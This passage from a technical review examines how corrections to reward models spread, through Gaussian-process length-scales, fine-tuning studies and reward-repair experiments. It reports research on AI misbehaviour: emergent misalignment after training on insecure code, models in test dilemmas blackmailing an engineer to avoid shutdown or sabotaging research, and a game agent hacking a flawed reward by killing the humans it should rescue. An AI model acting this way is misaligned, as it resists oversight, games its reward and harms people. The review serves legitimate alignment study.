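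Another check supports the idea that the useful similarity comes from pretraining. Razin and colleagues took the language models before any reward training and found the direction that separated the original agreements from the disagreements by the widest margin. That direction correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs in models already tuned to follow instructions, and about 97% of them in the other models.

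The test still differs considerably from making a single correction. Training made 50 passes over the 80 prompts, so the model saw each original wording about 1,000 times. Agreement and disagreement also differ unusually clearly in meaning, and every comparison trained the same preference. A correction that contradicts thousands of earlier comparisons would be much harder to spread, even if the representations group the answers well.

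### Results on ordinary preference data

The advantage was smaller on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 comparisons of chat answers, and separately on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, linear layer | Accuracy, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
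| Chat | New chat answers | 75% | 65% |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased | 69% | 58% |
| Chat | The same answers, in French | 65% | 62% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51% | 74% |
| Chat | Code | 75% | 83% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat | 49% | 48% |

Models with a linear layer applied what they learned from chat to new wordings and partly to other languages. Accuracy still fell by about six percentage points when another language model paraphrased the answers, although 39 of the 40 paraphrases the researchers checked by hand preserved the meaning. The representations must therefore reflect wording as well as meaning.

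Training spread poorly across subjects. After training on mathematics, the reward model ranked chat answers at chance level, and after training on chat, it did the same with one set of mathematical solutions. The implicit reward did much better on that set, but Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. A developer who corrected a faulty mathematical proof could not count on the reward model to penalise the same kind of carelessness in a conversation.

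### When one text spreads too far

Some evidence about how far a single example spreads comes from language models that learn to predict text. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted one new text at a time into a model's training. One text made odd claims about hurricanes and ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin, an effect the researchers call priming.

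They wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of another language model and ran a separate experiment for each. The texts ranged from plain facts to randomly shuffled words, and each contained one of 12 keywords from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. In the main procedure, the new text replaced one of the eight texts in each training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. When they showed the new text only once every 20 batches, the pattern was clear after three presentations.

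Priming was much weaker outside the keyword's own theme, so learning about vermilion affected answers to questions about colours much more than answers to questions about jobs. Priming also depended on how surprising the keyword was. It usually occurred when the model had given the keyword a probability of less than about one in a thousand in the new text, and there was very little above that level. This relationship held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families.

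Corrections to a reward model are surprising because people make them where the model is wrong. But the score that Sun and colleagues used, the average ratio of the keyword's probability after training to its probability before, does not separate the size of a change from how far it spreads. A surprising text gives the model a larger error to correct, so it could affect other contexts more even if the spread stayed the same. Priming rose with how well the model learned the text itself in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

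Two methods reduced priming. The first was to rewrite the text with intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. For the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models. The second was to discard the largest 8% of the changes to the model's weights. In PaLM 2 this lowered the median score by 96%, while the model still largely remembered the text. A high gain therefore need not cause unwanted spread, though nobody yet knows why the second method works.

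These experiments measure the probability of a word, but a reward model with a linear layer does not output words. Part of the priming effect may come from a general increase in the keyword's probability, which has no direct counterpart in such a reward model. That increase would matter more for an implicit reward.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found a much broader kind of spread when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment. Harmful answers made up 20% of its responses to eight selected questions and 6% of its responses to a wider set of 48. When the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The code had hardly changed, so the spread must have depended on what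 the examples implied about the author's intentions.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest controlled test so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They used 3,202 test items and removed those that overlapped with the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, so fine-tuning on the subject alone does not explain the effect.

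Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so the overall rate can hide where a narrow lesson has spread. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and other researchers have found that such rates can change a great deal with the judge and scoring threshold.

These results come from policies trained on thousands of examples to produce text, so they do not show that one comparison would change a reward model as widely. They are still relevant because large reward models start from the same pretrained networks, and several studies suggest that the broad changes come from structure already in those networks.

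Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for that structure in a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model read the same answers twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. He compared the model's internal activations across the two readings and found a few directions that distinguished the two kinds of speaker. The directions from four unrelated subjects, one of them code, overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

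Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could keep the gain from a correction while preventing its spread.

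Nadaf also used a tangent-kernel calculation, adapted to the Adam optimiser, to measure how the first training step on insecure code would affect answers to unrelated questions. The step favoured misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. The difference was about 7% of the effect the two steps had in common. For individual questions, the first-step measurement correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual movement over up to 375 steps.

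Most of that forecast reflected how easily the answers to each question moved under any training, which makes it less useful for planning a correction. A training step on harmless chat text favoured the misaligned answers more strongly than a step on insecure code did. When the fine-tuned models wrote their own answers, those trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the educational version.

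Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example. This is consistent with an argument, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than one confined to the task. If the same is true of reward models, a small correction may spread widely because a general change fits it more easily than an exception would.

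### When training spreads too little

Anthropic's work on its Claude models includes a clear case of training that was too narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from taking unethical actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant behaved well. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

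| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the measured rate but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues regard this as risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Someone who checked only cases like the corrected ones would have thought the correction had spread.

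The advice dataset worked better even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemmas, and it contained no autonomous actions. It matched the best result on the tests with a small fraction of the data, and it gave the best overall score on an older version of the audit. The quality of the data mattered a great deal, as the misalignment rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

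This is again evidence about a policy, and it came from a large amount of text. It also gives reason to doubt that pretrained networks will automatically spread a correction by meaning. A written response can explain why an action is wrong, whereas a reward-model correction is usually a score or a choice between two answers. The model has to infer the reason from the difference between the answers, and many reasons may fit.

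Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting responses with a reward model, the preference model that Anthropic used in its reinforcement learning from human feedback. This worked even less well than the simple filter for good actions. They believe the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in these situations. If they are right, even a large reward model's training did not spread far enough to cover a new setting.

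Single-example experiments also show that training can have a narrow effect. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) fine-tuned Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on individual statements about invented things and measured how the probability of related statements changed. The effect depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was no more likely to produce "A is bigger than C" than "C is bigger than A".

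The model did much better when the same statements appeared in its prompt. It could therefore use their meaning there, but the effect of changing its weights did not spread by meaning in the same way. Good representations may not be enough if the whole network trains on a correction, because the tangent kernel also depends on how the output responds to all the other weights. The formula for a linear layer avoids this problem only because it keeps the representations fixed.

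### Tracing influence back to training data

Another way to study spread is to start from a model's output and ask which training examples influenced it. An influence function estimates how the loss on a query $z'$ would change if developers removed a training example $z$ and retrained the model:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Without $H^{-1}$, this would be the inner product of two loss gradients, which is closely related to the tangent kernel. $H^{-1}$ adjusts for the other training examples, somewhat as earlier labels change the covariance in a Gaussian process.

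In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples contain the information that a model needs. They trained small language models on as many as 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that supported a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and looked at cases that only the model with the full data had learned. For the pattern in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things that the fact connected.

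In models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such a sentence might mention Paris but not France. This suggests that training examples often affect an answer because they share a name with it, even when they don't state the relevant fact.

Errors in the estimates may partly explain this result, since influence functions rely on assumptions that neural networks usually violate. The models were also small. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues, who found that much of the influence in language models came from surface features, but that influential examples became more abstract as the models grew. The case for spread by meaning is therefore probably stronger for current reward models than for these small ones.

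### Changing what counts as similar

Developers can also change which inputs a pretrained model treats as similar before they fine-tune it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained language models on documents about how an AI system should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. Networks with the same architecture can therefore generalise differently from the same labels.

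This gives developers some influence over how far a correction spreads, but much less precise control than the length-scale of a Gaussian process does. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), training on documents created unintended links between behaviours. The links stayed hidden until fine-tuning the model on one behaviour brought out another, which could be harmful.

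## Can a length-scale match the scope a person intends?

A person who corrects a score rarely states how far the correction should reach. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward model gives +1 to every fast route, including one that knocks over a vase, and the owner labels that route −1. The owner may want to protect this vase, all vases, or everything that belongs to somebody. The label is −1 in all three cases. A Gaussian process still assigns a definite new score to every other route, because its kernel, set before the owner gave the label, determines how far the correction spreads.

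### One label, three scopes

Describe each route by the object it breaks, using three features that are either 0 or 1: whether the object is this particular vase, whether it is a vase at all, and whether someone owns it. A squared-exponential kernel can have a separate length-scale $\ell_j$ for each feature:

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \prod_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{2\ell_j^2}\right).$$

A feature contributes a factor of 1 if two routes agree on it. If they differ, it contributes 0.95 when its length-scale is 3 and 0.14 when its length-scale is 0.5. The table gives the spread from the labelled route when one feature has the short length-scale and the other two have the long one.

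| Feature with the short length-scale | Another vase | A neighbour's window | A dead branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is this vase | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Whether it is a vase | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Whether someone owns it | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

Each row corresponds to one of the owner's three possible meanings. A Gaussian process can match any of them, but only if the developer supplied the right features and picked the right row in advance.

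A person may also intend a correction to apply more like a rule than to a neighbourhood of similar cases. *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*, by Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues, models how people learn the relationship between two quantities from examples. Earlier models based on similarity matched people well between the examples but poorly beyond them, where people tend to continue a straight line. In the paper's fullest model, linear functions had 90% of the prior weight and the local-similarity kernel had 1%. Models of this kind were better than earlier ones at ranking functions by how hard people find them to learn. The experiments concerned functions of one variable, not judgments about right and wrong, but they give some reason to doubt that a person's intended scope fades smoothly with distance. A kernel can also express a rule, since every prior over functions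 of this type has an equivalent kernel, but someone has to choose that kernel.

### How developers choose length-scales

The simplest method is to set the length-scale by hand. *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) describes a common rule that makes the length-scale proportional to a typical distance between inputs, often the median. This rule ignores the labels, so it cannot reflect what anyone meant by them.

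The standard way to use the labels is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to all the labels before seeing them. Let $y$ be the vector of $n$ labels, $m$ the prior mean at the labelled cases and $K$ the matrix of kernel values between them. Then

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12 (y-m)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y-m) - \tfrac12 \log\left|K+\sigma^2 I\right| - \tfrac n2 \log 2\pi.$$

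The first term measures how well the labels fit the pattern expected under the kernel. The second penalizes complexity. A long length-scale makes the cases more strongly correlated, which shrinks the determinant and therefore the penalty, but it worsens the fit if similar cases have different labels.

Suppose the owner also labels the route that breaks the neighbour's window. The prior mean is +1, the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, as in the earlier examples. The table compares two of the three kernels and leaves out the constant last term.

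| Label for the window | Kernel's scope | Fit | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | All vases | −3.26 | −0.09 | −3.35 |
| −1 | All property | −2.01 | +0.45 | −1.56 |
| +1 | All vases | −1.84 | −0.09 | −1.93 |
| +1 | All property | −5.38 | +0.45 | −4.93 |

A developer who began with equal weight on all three kernels would now put 75% of the weight on the property kernel if the window's label was −1, and 2% if it was +1. Neither label helps distinguish "this vase" from "all vases", because those two kernels give the window the same spread.

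### Why one label says little about scope

Before the owner labels the window, the three kernels have the same marginal likelihood. There is only one label, so the matrix $K+\sigma^2 I$ is the single number $s^2+\sigma^2$, which does not depend on the length-scale.

In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) fitted a length-scale to one random observation of a function with 1,000 inputs. When they combined the likelihood with a prior over length-scales, the fitted value was the prior's most probable value. With ten observations, the fit moved away from that value, so the data had begun to affect it.

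A correction usually joins a larger dataset. It then adds one term to the log marginal likelihood,

$$-\frac{(y-r(x_0))^2}{2\,(k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2)} - \tfrac12\log\!\big(2\pi\,(k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2)\big),$$

where $r(x_0)$ and $k(x_0,x_0)$ are the score and variance before the correction. The length-scale matters here only through those two numbers. If the corrected case is far from all the earlier data, both stay close to their prior values for any plausible length-scale, and the label provides almost no information about scope. With 10,000 earlier labels, the new term also competes with 10,000 others.

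A correction that contradicts nearby labels is more informative, but refitting the kernel to include it favours a shorter length-scale, so the correction spreads less far. The shorter length-scale is right if the nearby labels are correct, but not if they contain the same mistake, because the person then wants a broad correction.

Learning a separate length-scale for each feature is harder still. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, prove that for common kernels the marginal likelihood depends on these length-scales only through the weighted distances between pairs of observed inputs. Ten cases form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 features, some changes to the length-scales leave the marginal likelihood unchanged but generally alter the predictions for new cases. In the vase example, if every object in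 the dataset belongs to somebody, the data cannot determine the length-scale for ownership, so whether the correction extends to dead branches depends only on the prior.

Tang and colleagues gave all the features one shared length-scale. This often worked better than separate length-scales, even on simulated functions in which the features differed, though separate length-scales did better when the differences were strongest. A shared length-scale is easier to estimate, but it cannot express the distinction between a vase and other property.

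Adding ordinary data may also move the length-scale in the wrong direction. In *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) prove that for very smooth, noise-free functions of one input, the fitted length-scale grows without limit as data accumulate. The growth they guarantee is slow. For functions with no high-frequency component, going from 100 labels to a million raises their lower bound by a factor of about 1.7. Still, thousands of labels from a region where the reward is smooth can make a later correction elsewhere spread further.

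### Too long and too short

An example with a sharp boundary shows what goes wrong when the length-scale is very short or very long. A robot puts a vase down near the edge of a table. The correct score is +1 if the vase's centre is over the table, because the vase stands, and −1 if the centre is past the edge, because it falls. The reward model starts by scoring every position +1. A person then gives a label of −1 to a vase whose centre is 2 cm past the edge.

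| Position of the vase's centre | Correct score | Length-scale 2 cm | Length-scale 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm inside the edge | +1 | +1.00 | +0.11 |
| 2 cm inside | +1 | +0.75 | −0.68 |
| 2 cm past (labelled) | −1 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| 6 cm past | −1 | +0.75 | −0.68 |
| 14 cm past | −1 | +1.00 | +0.11 |

The short length-scale does not correct the error at nearby positions, so a vase 6 cm past the edge still scores +0.75. The long one corrects that error but also penalises a vase standing safely 2 cm inside the edge. No length-scale in between can help, because the two positions are equally far from the label and their scores always change together.

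With the long length-scale, the model is overconfident at the safe position. The posterior standard deviation there is 0.47, so the correct score lies about three and a half standard deviations from the prediction. Pramanick and Karvonen say that, more generally, a length-scale that is too long smooths over local detail and makes the model overconfident, while one that is too short makes the prediction fall back quickly to the prior mean.

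Either the person or the developer can repair this. The person can add a label of +1 at 2 cm inside the edge. With the 10 cm length-scale, the five scores in the table then become +1.75, +0.48, −0.39, −0.93 and −0.56, which all have the right sign, although the first is too high. The developer can instead add a feature for whether the centre is past the edge and give it a length-scale of 0.5. A single label then leaves the safe position at +0.77 and lowers the one 6 cm past the edge to −0.68. This second repair works only if someone already knows where the boundary is.

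### Raw inputs with many features

Matching a length-scale to the intended scope becomes much harder when the inputs are raw measurements. Suppose each case has 100 independent standard normal features. For two random cases, the difference in one feature has a variance of 2, so its square has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. Over 100 features, the squared distance has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{800}$, or about 28.

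With a length-scale of 1, the typical spread is $e^{-100}$, so the correction changes practically nothing else. With a length-scale of 10, the typical spread is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Cases within one standard deviation of the typical distance have a spread between 0.32 and 0.42, so the correction changes almost everything by a similar amount.

Suppose only one of the 100 features matters to the person. A correction spreads barely more to a case that matches the corrected one exactly on that feature than to a random case. The matching case has an expected squared distance of 198 from the corrected one, which gives a spread of 0.372, compared with 0.368 for a random case.

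*SunBURST* (2026) describes the same effect for random points in a cube, where the nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away. Correlated features weaken the effect because they act like a smaller number of independent ones. The standard deviation of the squared distance is 14% of its mean with 100 independent features, but 63% with five.

Most current work on length-scales with many inputs comes from Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to choose the next expensive experiment. Researchers long thought that this worked only up to about 20 inputs. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, traced the trouble to short length-scales. With a fixed length-scale of 0.5, even 5,000 points spread evenly over a 24-dimensional cube were almost independent of one another under the model. Their remedy was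 a prior that grows with the number of inputs $D$:

$$\log \ell_j \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\sqrt2 + \tfrac12\log D,\; 3\right).$$

The most probable length-scale under this prior is about $0.2\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs. Two random points in a unit cube are about $\sqrt{D/6}$ apart. Both lengths grow in proportion to $\sqrt D$, so at this length-scale the spread between the points is about 0.14 for any number of inputs. With this prior, the standard method came first or second on five tasks with 124 to 6,392 inputs.

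Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found a related failure. Software usually fits length-scales by following the gradient of the marginal likelihood from a starting value. If that value is too short, the kernel between any two cases is so close to zero that the gradient vanishes numerically, and the length-scale stays where it started. For a squared-exponential kernel with a starting length-scale of 0.5, the chance of this for a random pair of cases exceeds 99% when there are 205 or more inputs. A developer could then believe that the length-scale had been fitted to the data when it was only the software's default. Starting at $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs, largely solves the problem.

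The length-scale cannot grow much faster than $\sqrt D$ either. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that the model would then allow only constant functions, so one correction would change every score equally. They mapped the inputs onto a sphere and found that linear kernels then matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to about 6,000 inputs.

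In the newest benchmark comparison, *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) found no compelling evidence that more complex models beat a well-implemented Gaussian process on six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs. They credit much of the Gaussian process's success to the prior that scales with dimension. They also tested the Gaussian process equivalent of an infinitely wide neural network, which did no better than the standard version and sometimes considerably worse. Since both are Gaussian processes, this gap must come from the kernels and their settings.

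Having many inputs does not rule out Gaussian processes, but finding one good setting is easier than scoring every case correctly. Papenmeier and colleagues present evidence that, with around 1,000 inputs, good results came from searching close to the best points found so far, not from an accurate model of the whole function. They also note that a function that varies quickly requires a short length-scale, which leaves the model unable to capture the function globally. Long length-scales work when the function is simple, but for a reward with many sharp exceptions they would cause the over-correction seen at the table's edge.

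### Learning the kernel

The natural reply is that the model can learn what counts as similar. In deep kernel learning, a neural network $g_\phi$ first turns each input into a short vector of features, and an ordinary kernel compares those vectors:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\big(g_\phi(x),\,g_\phi(x')\big).$$

Training usually adjusts the network's weights $\phi$ to maximise the marginal likelihood, as if they were thousands of extra length-scales. If the network learns a feature for ownership, the kernel can spread a correction from a vase to a window even though their images look nothing alike.

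Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, showed how a deep kernel can fail. On 200 points with a single input, an ordinary squared-exponential kernel gave a smooth, accurate fit. A deep kernel gave a jagged fit and overfitted more than a plain network with the same layers. Under the deep kernel, the correlation between almost any two inputs was close to 1. If a correction were the only data such a model had, it would change every score by nearly the same amount.

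*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* bases its explanation of overfitting on a proof that, when the signal variance is learned too, the fit term always equals $-n/2$ at the optimum. Differences between kernels then come from the complexity term, which a flexible kernel can improve by correlating all the points. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that the best signal variance depends on how well the rest of the kernel fits the labels, so the complexity term still reflects the fit. They add that the original argument would also predict huge length-scales for ordinary kernels, which is not what happens in practice. This is a good objection to the explanation, but it does not undermine the measurements of overfitting, and Wilson and colleagues agree that results are sensitive to the training method.

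Ober and colleagues also tested several training methods on photographs, by predicting a person's age and by classifying CIFAR-10 images. "Pretrained" here means the network first learned the same task in the ordinary way.

| Method | Error in predicted age (standardised) | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.40 | 79% |
| Deep kernel, trained from scratch | 0.40 | 63% |
| Deep kernel, pretrained features kept fixed | 0.31 | 78% |
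| Deep kernel, pretrained and then trained jointly | 0.38 | 79% |
| Plain network, averaged over sampled weights | 0.16 | 79% |
| Deep kernel, averaged over sampled weights | 0.16 | 78% |

Keeping the features fixed helped with ages, though the results varied a lot between runs. Training on small random batches also reduced overfitting. Averaging over many plausible settings of the weights, instead of picking the single best one, helped most, and it helped the plain network just as much.

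Corrections are few, and small datasets are the hardest case. Wilson and colleagues recommend an objective that scores how well the model predicts some of the labels given the others, and report that this helps most when data are scarce. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) instead learns the kernel across many related tasks.

Deep Gaussian processes replace the neural network with more Gaussian processes, so the model also represents uncertainty about the features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* used two layers to learn rewards from a few demonstrations and outperformed earlier methods on simulated navigation and driving tasks. But the features are now unknown quantities inside the kernel, so the update can no longer be computed exactly, and the researchers had to derive an approximation to train the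 model.

### What remains of the contrast

When a network supplies fixed features, much of the difference between the two kinds of model disappears, because a Gaussian process can use those features to spread a correction just as the network's linear layer does. If the developer retrains the features after every correction, the deep kernel changes too, so the developer can't use the one-label formula to calculate the spread in advance.

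The Gaussian process is still better at expressing uncertainty. In the CIFAR-10 test with sampled weights, the deep kernel was slightly less accurate than the plain network but gave noticeably better probabilities, especially for the pictures it got wrong. That could help a developer decide which case to ask about next. But the posterior variance is calculated for a fixed kernel, so it doesn't include doubt about which kernel fits the owner's meaning. To discover that doubt, the developer has to keep several candidate kernels, as in the vase example, and ask about a case where their predictions differ, such as the window.

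## Does a correction survive further optimisation?

After someone corrects a reward model, developers train the policy on it again, and that training favours whatever now scores highest. A correction can fix nearly every case the person had in mind and still fail if the model scores even one bad behaviour above good behaviour.

### Why average spread is the wrong test

Suppose the walking robot's reward model wrongly scores the stationary pose +1 and a motionless crouch +0.9, while a proper stride, which deserves +1, gets only +0.8. The knee bends 40° further in the crouch than in the pose, and the stride's joint speeds differ greatly from those in both. The model is a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 10° and the same variances as before. A person labels the pose −1 and later gives the crouch the same label.

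| Behaviour | Correct score | Before | After correcting the pose | After correcting the crouch too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary pose | −1 | +1.00 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Crouch | −1 | +0.90 | +0.90 | −0.83 |
| Proper stride | +1 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

After the first correction, poses near the stationary one also score much lower, so the correction has spread as the person hoped. But the spread is only 0.0003 at the crouch, which is four length-scales away, and the retrained policy crouches instead of walking. The robot walks only after the second correction.

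Spread still affects how many rounds the repair takes, because a correction that spreads further removes more errors at once. But only errors that outscore good behaviour affect what the policy learns to do. An error that scores +0.5 does no harm while the stride scores +0.8. If a correction spreads too far and lowers the stride to +0.4, that error becomes the highest-scoring option.

Whether a correction survives also depends on the amount of search. A simple way to optimise is to draw $K$ behaviours at random and keep the one with the highest score. If a fraction $q$ of all behaviours are errors that outscore every good behaviour, this method picks such an error with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. If $q$ is 1%, a correction that removes nine tenths of these errors cuts it to 0.1%.

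| Behaviours drawn | Chance of picking an error, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ten times as much search cancels the benefit of the correction. Reinforcement learning may cancel it sooner, because it concentrates on high-scoring regions instead of sampling at random.

A correction that shrinks every error holds up much better under further optimisation than one that leaves a few unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies errors with thin tails, such as Gaussian errors. If Gaussian errors have mean zero for each prompt and standard deviation $s$, the expected overestimate of the answer selected from $K$ candidates is at most $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$. Halving every error halves this limit, and a search over a thousand candidates would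 have to grow to a trillion to restore the original limit.

### The "Humans" game

Stuart Armstrong built a small video game called "Humans" to test whether an agent could repair a faulty reward. Humans fleeing danger enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right-hand side before they die. One key makes the leading human drill through the obstacle ahead. Another makes that human explode, which clears nearby obstacles but also kills anyone close by. A large yellow frowny face then appears to remind the player that this was a mistake. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar at the top of the screen.

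The training data came from a person playing well. A network learned to recognise rescues from the ten frames before and the ten frames after each one, and it was almost perfectly accurate on held-out recordings. But it had mostly learned to detect the yellow bar growing. In doctored images, a rescue that left the bar unchanged triggered the reward much less often than a longer bar with no rescue.

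The frowny face covered the score bar in yellow, so the network gave it a much higher reward than a real rescue. A policy trained on this reward learned to press the explode key repeatedly, killing everyone.

The repair needed no further human labels. The agent collected the frames that scored highest under its own policy and compared them with the high-scoring frames in the recordings. A classifier separated the two sets in its first pass through the data, faster than it could separate early levels of the game from later ones. This suggested an error but did not prove one, since the policy might have found a legitimate new way to save people. The agent then added the exploited frames to the training data as low-reward examples and relearned the reward.

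A new policy trained on the corrected reward pressed the drill key constantly, which is close to the best strategy, and saved nearly everyone. Its high-scoring frames were hard to tell apart from those in the recordings. Armstrong also trained policies on combinations of the old and new rewards. Those trained on the lower of the two, taken either at each moment or over a whole game, played near-optimally. An equal mix made training unstable, and giving the old reward twice the weight was disastrous.

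So the correction survived a round of retraining, although it used 720 low-reward examples rather than one. A reader then reran the code and tested what the corrected reward had learned, using one case in which the bar grew but nobody was saved and another in which someone was rescued but the bar stayed frozen.

| Examples added | Score when only the bar grows | Score for a rescue with the bar frozen |
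|---|---|---|
| Up to 720 exploited frames, labelled negative | 0.578 → 0.597 | Stayed near 0 |
| As few as 40 rescues with the bar frozen, labelled positive | 0.516 → 0.191 | Rose above 0 |

The negative examples stopped the explosions but left the underlying mistake almost unchanged. The reader's explanation was that these frames came from actual play, where a rescue always lengthens the bar, so they could remove a particular exploit but not teach the network to separate a rescue from the bar's length. The counterfactual positive examples, which showed something that never happens in the game, lowered the bar-only score even though nobody had labelled a bar-only frame as bad.

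The policy trained on negatives still played well because the game has no other way to lengthen the bar. If a new level included another yellow object in the same place, the old error could return. This was one small informal test in a toy game, and the different starting scores suggest that the two comparisons came from separate training runs. It still shows that a policy can behave well after a correction even if the reward model hasn't learned the right concept.

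### Repairing a reward in rounds

Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, retrains the policy after each correction. The policy trains on the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The method then fits its correction term $g$, adds it to the original proxy reward $\hat r$ and repeats the cycle, so new exploits can appear and be corrected in later rounds.

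The method fits $g$ with a three-part loss. Let $\tau_c$ be the trajectory the person chose in a comparison and $\tau_r$ the one they rejected. Let $D^+$ be the comparisons that the original proxy ranked correctly and $D^-$ the rest. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r+g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_c)^2+g(\tau_r)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_c)^2.$$

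The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second term discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The third discourages changes to the chosen trajectory's score where the proxy was wrong, so the easiest way to fit the comparison is to lower the rejected trajectory's score. If the proxy ranks the robot's stationary pose above a stride, the method will mostly lower the pose's score instead of raising the stride's. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked comparisons accumulate, so the method can still raise scores that are too low.

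This preference for lowering scores matters once the policy trains again. In a test with a simulated garden, the reference policy watered only three of the tomatoes. With the ordinary loss, the correction raised the rewards for those three, and the next policy copied the reference policy instead of looking for the others.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks in which the proxy leads to bad behaviour.

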